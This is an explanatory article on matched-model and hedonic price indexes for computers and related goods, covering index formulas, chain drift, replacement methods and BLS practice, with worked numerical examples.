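# Hedonic and matched-model price indexes for computers, software and AI services

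## What a price index must hold constant

A price index measures the average change in the prices of a group of goods or services between two periods. Statisticians usually set it to 100 in a reference period, so 105 means that prices are 5% higher than in that period. The average is meaningful only if the goods and services being compared stay the same. A shopper who pays more for a larger loaf has not necessarily faced a price increase. Changes in size or quality are a minor problem for bread but the main problem for computers, software and AI services, because this year's product may do several times the work of last year's for about the same money.

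Statistical agencies have two main ways to account for quality change. A matched-model index compares prices only for items that sellers offer unchanged in both periods. A hedonic index regresses products' prices on their measured characteristics, such as speed and memory, and uses that regression to hold the characteristics constant.

### Averaging price relatives

A price relative is an item's price in one period divided by its price in an earlier period. A laptop that goes from $800 to $720 has a price relative of 0.9. A price index is an average of such relatives, and the type of average can change the result substantially. Suppose one item doubles in price and another halves. The arithmetic mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, a 25% rise. The geometric mean, the square root of 2 × 0.5, is 1, or no change.

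The arithmetic version, known as the Carli index, can show a rise even when prices end where they started. If the two items return to their old prices in the following period, the index rises another 25%, for a total of 56% over the two periods. Diewert and Shimizu (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, require of a good formula that measuring backwards give the reciprocal of measuring forwards. The Carli index fails that test and the geometric mean passes it. Economists call the unweighted geometric mean of price relatives the Jevons index. For N items, it is the Nth root of the product of their price relatives.

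The Jevons index, as Keynes and others complained, gives the same weight to a product few people buy as to the market leader. Weighted formulas correct this. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles gross domestic product (GDP), illustrates them with a fruit stall in *Estimating Methods* (2023). In year 1 customers buy 10 apples at $0.20 and 30 oranges at $0.10. In year 2 they buy 20 apples at $0.25 and 20 oranges at $0.20. The price relatives are 1.25 for apples and 2 for oranges, and the overall rise in fruit prices depends on how one combines them.

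| Formula | Method | Rise in fruit prices |
|---|---|---|
| Jevons | Geometric mean of the relatives, with equal weights | 58.1% |
| Laspeyres | Cost of year 1's basket at year 2 prices, divided by its cost at year 1 prices | 70.0% |
| Paasche | The same calculation for year 2's basket | 50.0% |
| Fisher | Geometric mean of Laspeyres and Paasche | 59.7% |
| Törnqvist | Geometric mean of the relatives, with each item's average share of spending over the two years as its weight | 59.8% |

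The Laspeyres figure is the highest because it is calculated as if customers still bought 30 oranges after the price of oranges had doubled. The Paasche figure uses the quantities they bought after switching towards apples. Neither basket is a better choice than the other, which is the usual argument for the Fisher index. The Törnqvist index uses a different formula but gives nearly the same result as the Fisher. Diewert (2023), in *Consumer Price Index Theory*, shows that the two formulas approximate each other closely when prices and quantities do not vary too much between the periods.

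Statistical agencies often lack the spending data needed to weight individual products. The IMF's *Calculating Consumer Price Indices in Practice*, a draft chapter of the international manual on the subject, recommends the Jevons index in most such cases. Statistics Canada has used it as the standard formula at this level since 1995, and *The Canadian Consumer Price Index Reference Paper* gives the same lack of data as the reason.

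For comparisons over many periods, statisticians often chain an index, which means they calculate the change between each period and the next and multiply the results. BEA does this with a Fisher index for each pair of neighbouring years. Chaining keeps the weights current. BEA gives the example of defence equipment, for which prices from the 2000s would be a poor guide to the value of what the military bought in the 1940s. But chaining also compounds the errors of a bad formula. In a worked example from the IMF chapter, the prices of seven varieties of a product rise and fall for some months and then return to their original levels. The chained Carli index ends 6.7% too high, while the chained Jevons index ends at 100, the correct value. The chained Jevons index always agrees with a direct comparison of the first and last periods as long as the set of items never changes, but in computing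 the set changes constantly.

### Log rates and annual rates

Large price changes are easier to handle in logarithms. The log change in a price is the natural logarithm of its price relative, so a doubling is ln 2, or 0.69, and a halving is −0.69. In percentages these changes are +100% and −50%, which do not look like opposites. Log changes can also be added across periods, whereas price relatives have to be multiplied, and the log of a Jevons index is the average of the items' log changes.

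The percentage change in a price is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the log change, minus 1. For small changes, the log and percentage figures are nearly equal. *Quality Adjustment in the BLS Price Programs* (Sawyer, Schneider and Watkins, 2021) converts a log change of −0.02 into a fall of 1.98%. The gap is much larger at the rates of price decline common in computing. A log change of −0.51 leaves a price at e^−0.51, or 0.60, of its earlier level, so **a fall of 0.51 in logs is a fall of about 40%**, not 51%. A fall in logs can also exceed 1, although a price cannot fall by more than 100%. For example, a fall of 1.5 in logs is a fall of 78%.

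Annualising makes changes over different lengths of time comparable by converting each to the change that a year at the same pace would produce. A price that rises 5% in a quarter has an annual rate of 1.05 to the fourth power, minus 1, or 21.6%. Annualising a log change only takes multiplication, so 0.049 a quarter is 0.195 a year. If a product's price falls from $100 to $36 in two years, the log change is −1.02, and half of that is an annual log rate of −0.51, the same 40% fall a year as before. Annual rates from very short spans can mislead, because a 10% cut in a single month becomes a fall of 72% a year even if the seller has no intention of cutting the price again.

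### The CPI, the PPI and the PCE price index

Work on computing prices often refers to three official American indexes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) produces the consumer price index (CPI) and the producer price index (PPI). The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) produces the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), the national accounts' measure of consumer spending.

The CPI tracks the prices urban consumers pay for a representative basket of goods and services. According to BLS's *Consumer Price Index* (2020), a chapter of its handbook of methods, governments and firms use the index to adjust tax brackets, eligibility for public assistance, wages and rents, so it directly affects hundreds of millions of people. BLS first computes 7,776 basic indexes, one for each combination of 32 areas and 243 types of item, mostly as weighted geometric means of price relatives.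 It then averages these into the totals that appear in the news.

The PPI measures the prices that domestic producers receive, which differ from what buyers pay by taxes, subsidies and distribution costs. BLS's *Producer Price Indexes* reports a sample of about 64,000 price quotations a month from more than 16,000 establishments. Firms use the PPI to adjust prices in long-term contracts, so a bakery's price can follow the price of wheat, for instance. The PPI also covers products that households seldom buy directly, such as microprocessors, which makes it the more important of the two BLS indexes for much of computing.

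The PCE price index covers much of what the CPI covers, and people often compare the two. It belongs to the same system of accounts as GDP, which includes consumer spending as a component. It also adjusts more readily than the CPI to changes in what people buy. In its series notes, FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives the example of shoppers who switch from beef to chicken when beef gets more expensive.

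### Splitting spending into price and quantity

For most parts of GDP, BEA knows how many dollars were spent but not how many units were bought, so it calculates real quantities by dividing spending in current dollars by a price index, called a deflator. If spending on a product is $14 and its price index is 112, real spending is $14 ÷ 1.12, or $12.50 in the prices of the reference year.

For a single product, anyone with full figures can check how a change in spending divides into price and quantity. Spending on apples at the fruit stall rose from $2 to $5, a ratio of 2.5, which equals the price relative of 1.25 times the doubling in the number of apples. Spending on all fruit rose by a ratio of 1.8, and dividing that by the Fisher price index of 1.597 gives a quantity index of 1.127. No count of "fruit" could confirm that figure. Because it comes from dividing by the price index, any error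 in the price index causes an opposite error in quantity. If a deflator for computers falls too slowly, measured real investment, and with it real GDP, grows too slowly. Most of BEA's deflators come from BLS, so decisions about how to price a computer in the PPI or the CPI also affect these measures.

A price index should compare like with like, such as the same sort of apples in year 1 and year 2. BLS aims for the CPI to track the cost of a set of goods and services of constant quality, but notes that in reality products disappear, new versions replace them and entirely new ones emerge. A matched-model index works well for standardised goods. BEA considers it less accurate where characteristics, quality, market shares and prices are all changing fast, as they generally are in the computer market.

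### Three computers

A small invented market shows the difficulty. In month 1, a shop offers two computers. Computer A has a performance of 1 on a speed test and costs $100, while computer B has a performance of 4 and costs $200. In month 2, the shop adds computer C, which has a performance of 16 and costs $200. In the "sticky" version of the example, A and B keep their prices when C arrives, and in the "repriced" version, the shop halves both.

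| Computer | Performance | Month 1 | Month 2, sticky | Month 2, repriced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $100 | $100 | $50 |
| B | 4 | $200 | $200 | $100 |
| C | 16 | not yet on sale | $200 | $200 |

A and B are continuing items, with a price in both months. C is an entrant, first priced in month 2, so it has no price relative. With no sales figures, an unweighted formula such as the Jevons index is the natural choice. The two months are only illustrative, so there is no point in annualising the price changes.

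Suppose computer C costs what computer B cost a month earlier and has four times the performance. An office spends $2,000 on ten of B in month 1 and $2,000 on ten of C in month 2. If one C counts as one B, neither the price nor the quantity has changed. If one C counts as four Bs, because it does four times the work, the price has fallen by 75% and the office's real purchases have quadrupled. The receipts are consistent with either reading, and with any value in between. Four times the speed may be worth four times as much to a laboratory that runs simulations all night, but hardly any more to someone who types letters.

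Averaging the prices of whatever is on the shelf does not solve this problem. In the sticky version, the average rises from $150 to about $167 even though the shop has raised no prices and has added a far better machine at $200. BEA calls such an average, when taken over actual sales, a unit value index. It holds neither quality nor the mix of products constant.

The two versions differ only in how the shop priced its older machines. The new computer is the same in both and sells at the same price, so a buyer who wants the most performance for $200 is equally well off either way. How much did computer prices fall between month 1 and month 2, and should the answer be the same in both versions?

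## Following the prices of identical items

A matched-model index leaves out the new computer. It compares the earlier and later prices of A, does the same for B, and uses their average price change as the price change for computers in general.

A statistician specifies each item precisely enough for a price collector to find the same one every month. For a laptop, that means the model number and the configuration, including the processor, memory and storage. The collector records the item's price each month. The statistician then calculates a price relative for each item priced in two consecutive months, averages the relatives with a Jevons or weighted formula, and chains the monthly results. The method holds quality constant only by pricing the same items, which is why BLS, according to BEA (2000), makes a great effort to price an identical set each month.

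A new product has no price relative in the month it arrives, so it first affects the index a month later. Suppose that in month 3 the shop cuts the price of computer C from $200 to $180 and leaves the prices of A and B unchanged. C now has a price relative of 0.9, and the Jevons index for the month is the cube root of 1 × 1 × 0.9, or 0.965, a fall of 3.5%. The index includes C's price cut but does not directly reflect that C came onto the market at $200 with four times the performance of B.

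The matched-model method needs no regression, so nobody has to choose a functional form or defend a coefficient, and two people with the same prices and the same formula will get the same index. It also needs no list of characteristics. Shops' websites often show these in forms that are hard to extract, and different shops show different ones, as de Haan and Hendriks (2013) point out in *Online Data, Fixed Effects and the Construction of High-Frequency Price Indexes*. Matching holds constant even the features that no one has measured, such as the feel of a keyboard. It also copes with changes in what people buy. If customers switch to a more expensive item, the average price they pay goes up, but neither item's price relative changes. Krsinich and de Haan (2012) note that the difficulty lies with the items that enter and leave.

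### The repricing assumption

Leaving an entrant out amounts to an assumption about it. If the entrant had been on sale a month earlier, its price would have changed by the same proportion as the matched-model index. Aizcorbe, Corrado and Doms (2000), in *Constructing Price and Quantity Indexes for High Technology Goods*, write this in logs. For an entrant Z and a matched-model index I,

ln p(Z, now) − ln p(Z, before) = ln I(now) − ln I(before).

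The equation converts Z's current price into an implied price for the month before. If the index falls by 10% and Z enters at $90, its implied earlier price is $100.

Competition could make an index that follows identical items reflect improvements in new models. When a better machine arrives at the price of an old one, nobody who knows about both will buy the old one until its seller cuts the price enough to make up for the difference. The price cut then equals the value that buyers place on the improvement, so an index of old machines alone will include it. Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026), in *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, describe this as a law of one quality-adjusted price. Prices have to adjust quickly for this to work, and it works best when the new model is a close substitute for the old ones.

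The two versions of the computer shop differ in exactly this respect.

| | Repriced | Sticky |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative of A | 0.5 | 1 |
| Price relative of B | 0.5 | 1 |
| Matched-model Jevons index | **50% fall** | **no change** |
| Implied month 1 price of C | $400 | $200 |

The implied $400 is believable. In month 1 the shop charged twice as much for four times the performance ($100 for A and $200 for B), and at that rate a machine with a performance of 16 would have cost $400. In month 2 all three machines fit the same pattern at half the price. The implied $200 in the sticky version is much harder to accept, because C would have cost the same as B in month 1 with four times the performance, and B would hardly have sold. Perhaps the shop's customers have no use for the extra speed, in which case no change is the right answer. More likely B has stopped selling and the shop has not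 changed its listed price, but the matched-model index is the same in both cases.

### A test on computers and processors

By the 1990s most economists studying computer prices thought that matched-model indexes fell too slowly and that only hedonic indexes could capture improvements in the machines. Aizcorbe, Corrado and Doms, then all at the Federal Reserve Board, tested this view using unusually detailed quarterly estimates of price and sales for about 2,800 computer models sold in the United States from 1993 to 1998 and 91 varieties of Intel processor from 1993 to 1999. The data came from two market research firms, one of which adjusted Intel's list prices for volume discounts.

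For each product, they chained a matched-model Fisher index, weighted by current sales, and an unweighted Jevons index. They then ran a hedonic regression on all the quarters together and used the estimated effect of each quarter to measure the price change.

| Average annual change | Matched-model, Fisher | Matched-model, unweighted | Hedonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop PCs, 1993–98 | −28.9% | −30.3% | −28.2% |
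| Notebook PCs, 1993–98 | −23.1% | −24.9% | −22.8% |
| Intel desktop processors, 1993–99 | −59.9% | −57.8% | −60.0% |

The methods treat entrants differently, but in these data entrants brought in little revenue at first. The 400 MHz Pentium II accounted for 1.7% of Intel's desktop processor revenue in the quarter it appeared and 23.1% a year later, when it was a continuing item. On average, entrants accounted for 5.8% of revenue in their first quarter, and chips about to leave the market accounted for 1.1% in their last. The entrants' share is low partly because the data are frequent, so a new product has had little time to sell when it is first counted. Aizcorbe and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, such as a new music CD.

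A formula that they take from the economist Robert Feenstra indicates how much such small shares can matter. It assumes that buyers' willingness to switch between models can be summed up in one number, σ, the percentage by which relative sales shift when relative prices change by 1%. The log change in the true index is then the log change in the matched-model index plus

[ln(1 − entrants' share) − ln(1 − exits' share)] ÷ (σ − 1).

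With the average shares for Intel's desktop chips and a σ of 5, the correction is about −1.2% a quarter. If buyers are less willing to switch and σ is 2, it is nearly −5% a quarter, or about −18% a year. So a small revenue share is reassuring only if the new chips are good substitutes for the old ones, and the test did not measure σ.

Some of the agreement in the table is built in, because the hedonic regression and the matched-model index both draw only on models that sold in at least two periods. The regression contained no speeds or memory sizes. It gave each model its own constant, known as a fixed effect, to stand for everything about the model's quality. De Haan and Hendriks object that a regression with no information on characteristics cannot adjust for quality. A model with a price in only one period has no influence on the result, because its constant absorbs that price completely.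 With just two periods, the regression reproduces the matched-model Jevons index exactly. With more periods the two can differ, because the regression also uses matches between non-consecutive quarters.

A shorter version of the study, *When Do Matched-Model and Hedonic Techniques Yield Similar Price Measures?* (2003), partly answered this objection. For 44 Intel desktop chips, Aizcorbe, Corrado and Doms added a regression that explained prices by clock speed. It gave an average fall of 16.3% a quarter, against 18.2% for the fixed-effects regression, 18.0% for the unweighted matched-model index and 21.0% for a matched-model Törnqvist index. The clock-speed index, the only one that used a measured characteristic, fell the most slowly, contrary to the usual expectation. They attributed this to econometric faults such as misspecification. That is plausible, since speed was the only characteristic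 in the regression and they included it only as an illustration.

The work shows that differences between the methods, which can be large, all come from entrants, exits or weights. If exactly the same items are on sale in both periods, the characteristics cancel out and a standard hedonic regression gives the Jevons index. Aizcorbe and colleagues recall that Zvi Griliches, who did much to make hedonic indexes popular, used to say much the same: "If you have the right kind of data, you don't need hedonics."

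### Where matching goes wrong

Pakes (2003) got a very different result in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's*. His hedonic indexes for personal computers fell sharply while the matched-model indexes stayed near zero. He attributes the gap to selection. Goods that disappear tend to be those whose market value is falling, so the goods that remain are those whose prices have held up best. Suppose the computer shop had withdrawn B in month 2 instead of marking it down to $100, and had cut A only to $90. The matched-model index would show a 10% fall and omit B's loss of half its value.

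The IMF's producer price manual warns that where items turn over quickly, a matched sample represents the market less and less well the longer an agency follows it.

A matched-model index can also fall too fast. Suppose a shirt goes on sale each spring at $40 and is marked down to $20 because the season is ending, and then a new design that is no better replaces it at $40. A chained matched-model index halves every year, although shoppers pay the same each spring for much the same shirt. De Haan and Hendriks cite American data on women's tops in which a matched-model index had a strong downward trend that a hedonic regression removed. The same can happen with electronics if sellers launch each generation at a high price for eager buyers and then lower it, whatever their competitors do.

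The direction of the error therefore depends on how sellers set prices, and their practices can change. Intel marked down its older processors throughout the 1990s, as the method requires, but its posted prices for old chips later stopped falling.

### How often to match, and with what weights

Monthly matching keeps far more of the market in the index than annual matching. A laptop that comes out in February at $2,000 and sells for $1,200 in November, its last month, contributes a 40% fall to a monthly index. An index that compares one January with the next excludes the laptop.

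Short lives like this are common. Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler (2024), in *Do Price Deflators for High-Tech Goods Overstate Quality Change?*, studied monthly sales data from American shops from 2011 to 2020. The average desktop model lasted 24 months, and only about a tenth of the models on sale at the start were still sold two years later. In a typical month, new arrivals made up about 10% of desktop models but only 6% of spending, and models about to leave the market made up another 10% but only 2% of spending. Ehrlich, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2021), in *Quality Adjustment at Scale*, found that models of memory cards, headphones and several other products also started with small market shares, which peaked several quarters after launch.

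Sales weights affect a matched-model index even if every model survives. Aizcorbe and Pho (2005), in *Differences in Hedonic and Matched-Model Price Indexes*, calculated monthly matched-model indexes for more than 60 types of electronic goods. The unweighted index fell faster than the weighted one for all but nine types. For desktop PCs, the unweighted index fell about 40% a year and the weighted one 28%. This seems to be partly because models with few buyers had the steepest price cuts.

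But the gap can go in either direction. For DRAM, the main type of computer memory chip, the weighted index in the 2000 study fell by 38.4% a year from 1991 to 1998 and the unweighted one by 30.5%. For Intel's server and workstation processors, a 42% price cut on a single chip in early 1999 made the unweighted index fall at an annual rate of 73.5%, because few other chips in that group had prices in both quarters. The weighted Fisher index fell at an annual rate of 19.1%.

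Weights also complicate comparisons between methods, since the simplest hedonic indexes are unweighted. In the 2000 study, the hedonic index for Intel's desktop processors differed from the Fisher index by more than four percentage points, at an annual rate, in 15 of 27 quarters. In 12 of those quarters, nearly all of the gap came from the weights rather than from how the regression treated new chips. Comparing a published hedonic index with a weighted matched-model index therefore requires checking the effect of the weights before drawing conclusions about quality.

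### Chain drift

Frequent matching requires chaining, which can cause chain drift, an error in which the chained index differs from a direct comparison of the first and last periods. Unlike the Jevons index, sales-weighted indexes, even good ones such as the Törnqvist and the Fisher, can drift when the set of items stays fixed, because their weights change along with the prices.

Suppose two brands of detergent cost $10 each and split spending equally. In week 2, one goes on sale for $5 and takes 90% of spending. In week 3, its price returns to $10, and because shoppers have stocked up, it takes only 10%. The Törnqvist index gives the price cut a weight of 0.7, the average of 0.5 and 0.9, but gives the price rise a weight of only 0.5, the average of 0.9 and 0.1. The index therefore ends 13% lower than in week 1, even though both brands cost $10 again.

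Ivancic, Diewert and Fox (2011), in *Scanner Data, Time Aggregation and the Construction of Price Indexes*, looked for such effects in 19 categories of supermarket goods. Their choice of period for averaging prices changed the result of a chained superlative index (the family that includes the Fisher and the Törnqvist) by 0.28% to 29.73%. Monthly averaging did not remove the downward drift.

In computing, the likely cause is the product's life cycle rather than special offers. A new model gains market share while its price is above its lifetime average and loses share once its price is below it. Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler show algebraically, and find in their data, that this pattern makes a chained Törnqvist index fall faster than their benchmark, a spending-weighted regression over all the months at once with a fixed effect for each model.

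| Annual change, 2011–20 | Chained matched-model Törnqvist | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop computers | −11.9% | −5.7% |
| Notebook computers | −16.5% | −7.6% |
| Tablets | −17.4% | −13.8% |
| LCD televisions | −27.1% | −17.5% |
| Dot matrix printers | +0.7% | +0.2% |
| Calculators | +1.3% | +1.2% |

Over the period, desktop prices fell to about 28% of their starting level on the chained index and 56% on the benchmark. Using the chained index as a deflator would therefore put real purchases at the end of the period about twice as high as using the benchmark.

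It is debatable how much of the gap is drift. The benchmark is a weighted regression related to the one de Haan and Hendriks criticise, so it may miss some quality improvement, though Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler regard that criticism as unproven. They also left outliers in the data. Still, printers and calculators, whose prices and sales do not follow the usual life cycle, show only small gaps, as their explanation predicts. The result casts some doubt on earlier research in which Aizcorbe and her co-authors recommended chained, sales-weighted indexes for this kind of product.

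Diewert (2022), in *Scanner Data, Elementary Price Indexes and the Chain Drift Problem*, suggests multilateral formulas, which compare many periods at once, as a remedy. One of them, GEKS, calculates the change between two months through each month in the data and averages the results. Each new month of data alters the results for all the earlier ones, but statistical agencies do not accept continual revisions to their price indexes. They can avoid these revisions by estimating the formula over a moving window of, say, a year or more and adding only the latest month's change to the published series.

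### What counts as identical

Every matched-model index requires deciding which differences between items to ignore. Matching too loosely makes changes in quality look like changes in price. Between 1993 and 1998, for example, PC buyers could choose from about 20 brands with essentially the same processor. Anyone who matched PCs by processor alone would record a price increase whenever customers moved to a better-equipped machine.

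A strict definition can also miss price changes, because online shops sometimes give an unchanged product a new article number. If a shop lists a $50 kettle again under a new number at $60, a program that matches by number treats it as one product leaving and another entering, so the index omits the 20% increase. De Haan and Hendriks call these hidden price changes and note that the fixed-effects regression misses them as well. Matching by a few important features would catch them, but automatically collected web prices often lack the necessary product descriptions.

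Subscriptions create the opposite problem, because the name and the plan can stay the same while the seller changes the product. A price collector would treat this month's version and last month's as one item and count none of the improvement. Competition would not help either, as Barbarino and colleagues suggest for software with frequent AI updates, because the seller leaves no old version on the market to mark down.

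## Replacing an item that has left the market

A researcher with full sales data can drop a discontinued model from a matched-model index without replacing it. BLS works from a sample, which would shrink every month if BLS did not replace discontinued items. When an item disappears, the price collector uses a checklist of its important characteristics to choose a replacement, and an analyst decides how to treat the price difference between the two.

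The CPI had 31,023 replacements in 2020, equal to 4.3% of the prices collected, according to Sawyer and colleagues. On average across types of goods and services, analysts compared a third of the replacements directly with the old item, adjusted a fifth for quality and judged nearly half not comparable. Turnover in electronics can be much faster. *Hedonic Quality Adjustments in the U.S. CPI* (Liegey 2002) cites research in which about 15% of the televisions in the CPI sample disappeared for good each month.

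Suppose the computer shop withdraws B after month 1 and the collector replaces it with C. Both cost $200, but C has four times the performance.

### Direct comparison, overlap pricing and linking

Direct comparison treats the replacement as the same product, so any difference in price counts as a price change. In the computer shop, it shows no change because the old and new models both cost $200. This is reasonable if the replacement is the same machine with a new model number. Otherwise, the index will be too high when products are improving and too low when sellers cut quality without cutting the price.

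Overlap pricing needs a month in which both items were available. In an example from Sawyer and colleagues, a company drops a tyre that cost $105 last month and offers one that cost $103 last month and costs $107 now. The index records the new tyre's rise from $103 to $107, or 3.9%, and treats the $2 gap between the tyres last month as a difference in quality. That assumption fails if the old item was on clearance. The index has already recorded the markdown as a fall in price, and switching to a full-price replacement doesn't reverse that fall, so the index ends up too low. If the seller never marks down an outdated item, the index is too high. The PPI uses overlap prices but the CPI does not. Overlap pricing can't be used in the computer shop example because C had no price in month 1.

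When BLS has neither an overlap price nor an estimate of what the quality difference is worth, it links the replacement in with an imputed price change. Analysts assume that the old item's price would have moved in line with other prices in its group, and they attribute the rest of the price gap between the old and new items to quality. Suppose computer B, last priced at $200, is replaced by C, which also costs $200, and the only other computer in the shop is A, which cost $100 when B was last priced. If A still costs $100, B's imputed price is still $200, and C counts as equal in quality to B. If A has fallen to $50, B's imputed price is $100, and C counts as twice as good.

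The imputed price change can be much larger than the difference between the old and new items' prices. In another BLS example, a steel foundry replaces a $28.90 casting with one at $29.30. Judging by the other prices in the group, the old casting would have gone up to $33.50. The index therefore records a rise of about 16% (the slide gives 14.9% because of an arithmetic error), although the new casting costs only 1.4% more than the old one did.

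BLS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Hedonic Quality Adjustment in the CPI* notes that in many categories most price change happens when a new version comes out. Setting changed items aside biases the index if their prices move differently from those of unchanged items. If sellers use a new version to raise prices, linking omits the rise and makes the index too low. In computing, a new version more often brings a lower price for the same performance, so linking makes the index too high.

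### Putting a value on the difference

An explicit quality adjustment adds or subtracts an estimated money value for the difference between the two items. At the rate the shop charged for performance in month 1, a machine like C would have cost about $400, or $200 more than B. If the extra performance is worth that $200, the index should compare $400 with C's actual price of $200, which is a 50% fall.

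The treatment of C affects a Jevons index of the shop's two sampled computers as follows.

| Treatment of C | Price change for the replaced item | Index if A stays at $100 | Index if A falls to $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | None | No change | 29% fall |
| Linking | Same as A's | No change | 50% fall |
| Adjustment of $200 | 50% fall | 29% fall | 50% fall |

If the shop has not changed A's price, only the explicit adjustment captures the improvement. If the shop has halved A's price, linking gives the same result as the explicit adjustment without anyone having to put a value on performance.

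The value of the extra performance has to be in the prices of the month whose price is being adjusted. The $200 is a month 1 value, so it should be added to B's month 1 price. Subtracting it from C's month 2 price would leave a price of zero. If computer prices have halved, the extra performance is worth only $100 in month 2. Subtracting that from C's price leaves $100 to compare with B's $200, which is the same 50% fall.

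In BLS's worked examples, the CPI adds the value of the quality improvement to the old price, and the PPI subtracts it from the new one. The two methods give nearly the same result for small improvements but can differ more for larger ones. Sawyer and colleagues describe a broadband plan that gets 50% faster while its price rises from $40 to $45, and they value the extra speed at $8.01. Adding that to the old price gives a price fall of 6.3%, while subtracting it from the new price gives a fall of 7.5%.

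### Cost to the producer and worth to the user

The PPI usually values an improvement by what it costs the producer. *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index* (BLS, 2011) gives the example of a firm that replaces a steel nail priced at $1.25 with a galvanised one at $2.00 and reports that galvanising adds 50 cents to its costs. The index subtracts the 50 cents, compares $1.50 with $1.25, and shows a 20% rise rather than the unadjusted 60%. This suits the PPI, which in theory tracks what producers receive for the output of a fixed set of inputs.

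The CPI treats new cars in much the same way, using values from the PPI with a retail markup. In one example, a car's list price rises from $33,550 to $34,750, but the new model has $908 worth of extra features, so the adjusted rise is 0.85% instead of 3.6%.

A consumer index, though, should value quality by its worth to the user. In a competitive market, that worth is often close to the production cost, because manufacturers add a feature only if buyers will pay what it costs. The two can differ if the law requires the feature. If a car maker spends $200 on compulsory safety equipment, the PPI counts $200 of extra quality, even if some buyers would rather have kept the money.

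The gap is much wider in computing, where better components often cost no more to make than the ones they replace. If C costs the same to build as B, the cost-based adjustment is zero and the index shows no change, although a month earlier users would have paid $200 more for C's performance. BLS compared a $1,200 desktop from 2004, with 1 gigabyte of memory and a 60-gigabyte hard drive, with a $1,200 desktop from 2010, with 8 gigabytes of memory and a 700-gigabyte hard drive. It concluded that producers' costs were unlikely to capture such changes.

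A hedonic adjustment instead takes its values from a regression on market prices. Its accuracy depends on whether the regression includes the features buyers pay for and separates their effects correctly. If a new model improves in some way that the regression omits, the adjustment is too small and the index too high. The adjustment can also be too large. If expensive computers have both more memory and better cases, for example, a regression that omits case quality will attribute too much of the price to memory, and the index will fall too far when memory increases.

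### Personal computers since 1990

Desktop computers changed too fast for the PPI to follow identical models. *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index* (Holdway 2001) puts the average life of an unchanged model in the PPI sample at about three months. After experiments that began in 1987, the PPI introduced computer price indexes in December 1990 and has used hedonic values in them from the start.

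Holdway illustrates the method with a regression on 685 desktops that producers were selling online in June 1999, which estimated the value of memory at $1.686 a megabyte. Suppose a manufacturer doubles the memory in a $1,500 computer from 32 to 64 megabytes, keeps the price the same and cannot tell BLS what the upgrade cost. The extra 32 megabytes are worth 32 × $1.686, or $53.95, so the adjusted price is $1,446.05, a fall of 3.6%. Without the regression, Holdway writes, BLS would have compared the two prices directly and the PPI would have shown no change.

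Such values go out of date quickly. A later regression, in BLS's 2011 paper, valued memory at $25.77 a gigabyte, or about 2.5 cents a megabyte. In that paper's example, a $1,000 computer gains 1.5 gigabytes, worth $38.66. At the 1999 value, the same memory would have been worth about $2,590, more than twice the price of the computer. But the PPI could update its regression model for desktops only once a quarter, because each update took about two weeks of data collection and another two of analysis.

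The CPI began to use the PPI's values for personal computers in January 1998. Liegey reports that BLS estimated these values lowered the growth rate of the CPI's computer index by 6.5% a year over the part of 1998 it studied, without any adjustment for processor speed. BLS states in *How BLS Measures Price Change for Personal Computers and Peripheral Equipment* that it considered the values for processor speed unreliable and never applied them in the CPI.

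Those values were large. In the June 1999 regression a megahertz was worth $3.53, so upgrading from 400 to 500 megahertz would have taken $353 off the adjusted price of a $1,500 computer. BLS does not explain its decision there, but Holdway gives a likely reason when he warns that one processor can be significantly faster than another with the same megahertz rating. A regression on megahertz would miss that difference.

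BLS used hedonic values for computers in the CPI until September 2003. It then used attribute cost adjustment, which values the difference between two computers using the prices of their components. BLS staff found these prices on the internet, and by 2008 they kept a database of 250 to 300 desktop component prices, which they updated monthly.

### What BLS does now

The CPI still uses attribute costs for computers. BLS's *Measuring Price Change in the CPI*, last revised in February 2025, lists five categories: processor model, memory, storage, video card and monitor size. The prices are what component makers charge computer manufacturers, so the method reflects producer cost more than value to the user, even though the CPI is a consumer index. The values are only weeks old, which is the method's great advantage, but it omits anything without a category, such as battery life or weight. It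 can also miss gains in performance. For example, if a chipmaker launches a faster processor at the old one's price and does not mark the old one down, the difference in component cost is zero.

BLS also decides when to replace an item. For most goods, the CPI follows an item until it leaves the market. If collectors did this with computers, they would soon be pricing the worst machines in the shop, so since January 2000 they have used directed substitution. BLS sorts computers into high-end, mainstream and economy models and updates the definition of each class every six months. Collectors then switch to a newer computer of the same class, even if the old one is still on sale.

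The PPI has kept its regressions. In 2021, Sawyer and colleagues listed hedonic models for desktops, notebooks, servers, microprocessors and broadband.

Since 2018, the CPI has combined directed substitution with hedonic values for smartphones. Every April and November, analysts identify phones that are two or more generations old and randomly select which of them to replace with a current model. They also re-estimate the regression then, using prices and characteristics from a market research firm. In each of these months, they make adjusted substitutions for about 10% of the phones in the sample.

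In the first two years that BLS adjusted smartphone prices for quality, the CPI's index for telephone hardware, which includes smartphones, fell by 24.1%. The index would have fallen by 14.9% if BLS had instead linked in the new phones using imputed price changes. BLS makes no comparable adjustment for software.

### Does hedonic adjustment hide inflation?

Critics often complain that hedonic adjustment hides inflation, because statisticians can see a higher price, decide that the product is better and report a fall. An example from BLS shows why people find this plausible. A 27-inch tube television that cost $250 disappears, and its replacement is a 42-inch plasma set at $1,250. BLS estimates from the regression that the plasma set would have cost $1,345 a month earlier, so the CPI records a fall of 7.1%, although the shelf price is five times as high.

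BLS argues that it should adjust because the shelf prices belong to different products and because setting changed items aside can bias the index. Even without the regression, BLS would be unlikely to record a 400% rise for two such different televisions. It would more probably judge them not comparable and use the average price change of other televisions.

Compared with that alternative, hedonic values often change the index only slightly, and they sometimes raise it. In the studies Liegey collects, they would have made the television index about 0.1% a year lower between 1993 and 1997, and the audio equipment index 1.4% higher in 1998. The 6.5% difference for computers was far larger than either, but the CPI no longer uses hedonic values for computers.

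Even large effects on these products barely move the whole CPI, because households spend little on them. Computers had a weight of 0.322% in September 2026. At that weight, lowering their index by 6.5% a year would lower the whole CPI by 0.02 percentage points a year. The smartphone adjustments lowered the telephone hardware index by about 5 points a year, which at a weight of 0.4% also comes to 0.02 points. These calculations leave out clothing and housing, where BLS has used hedonic values for longer.

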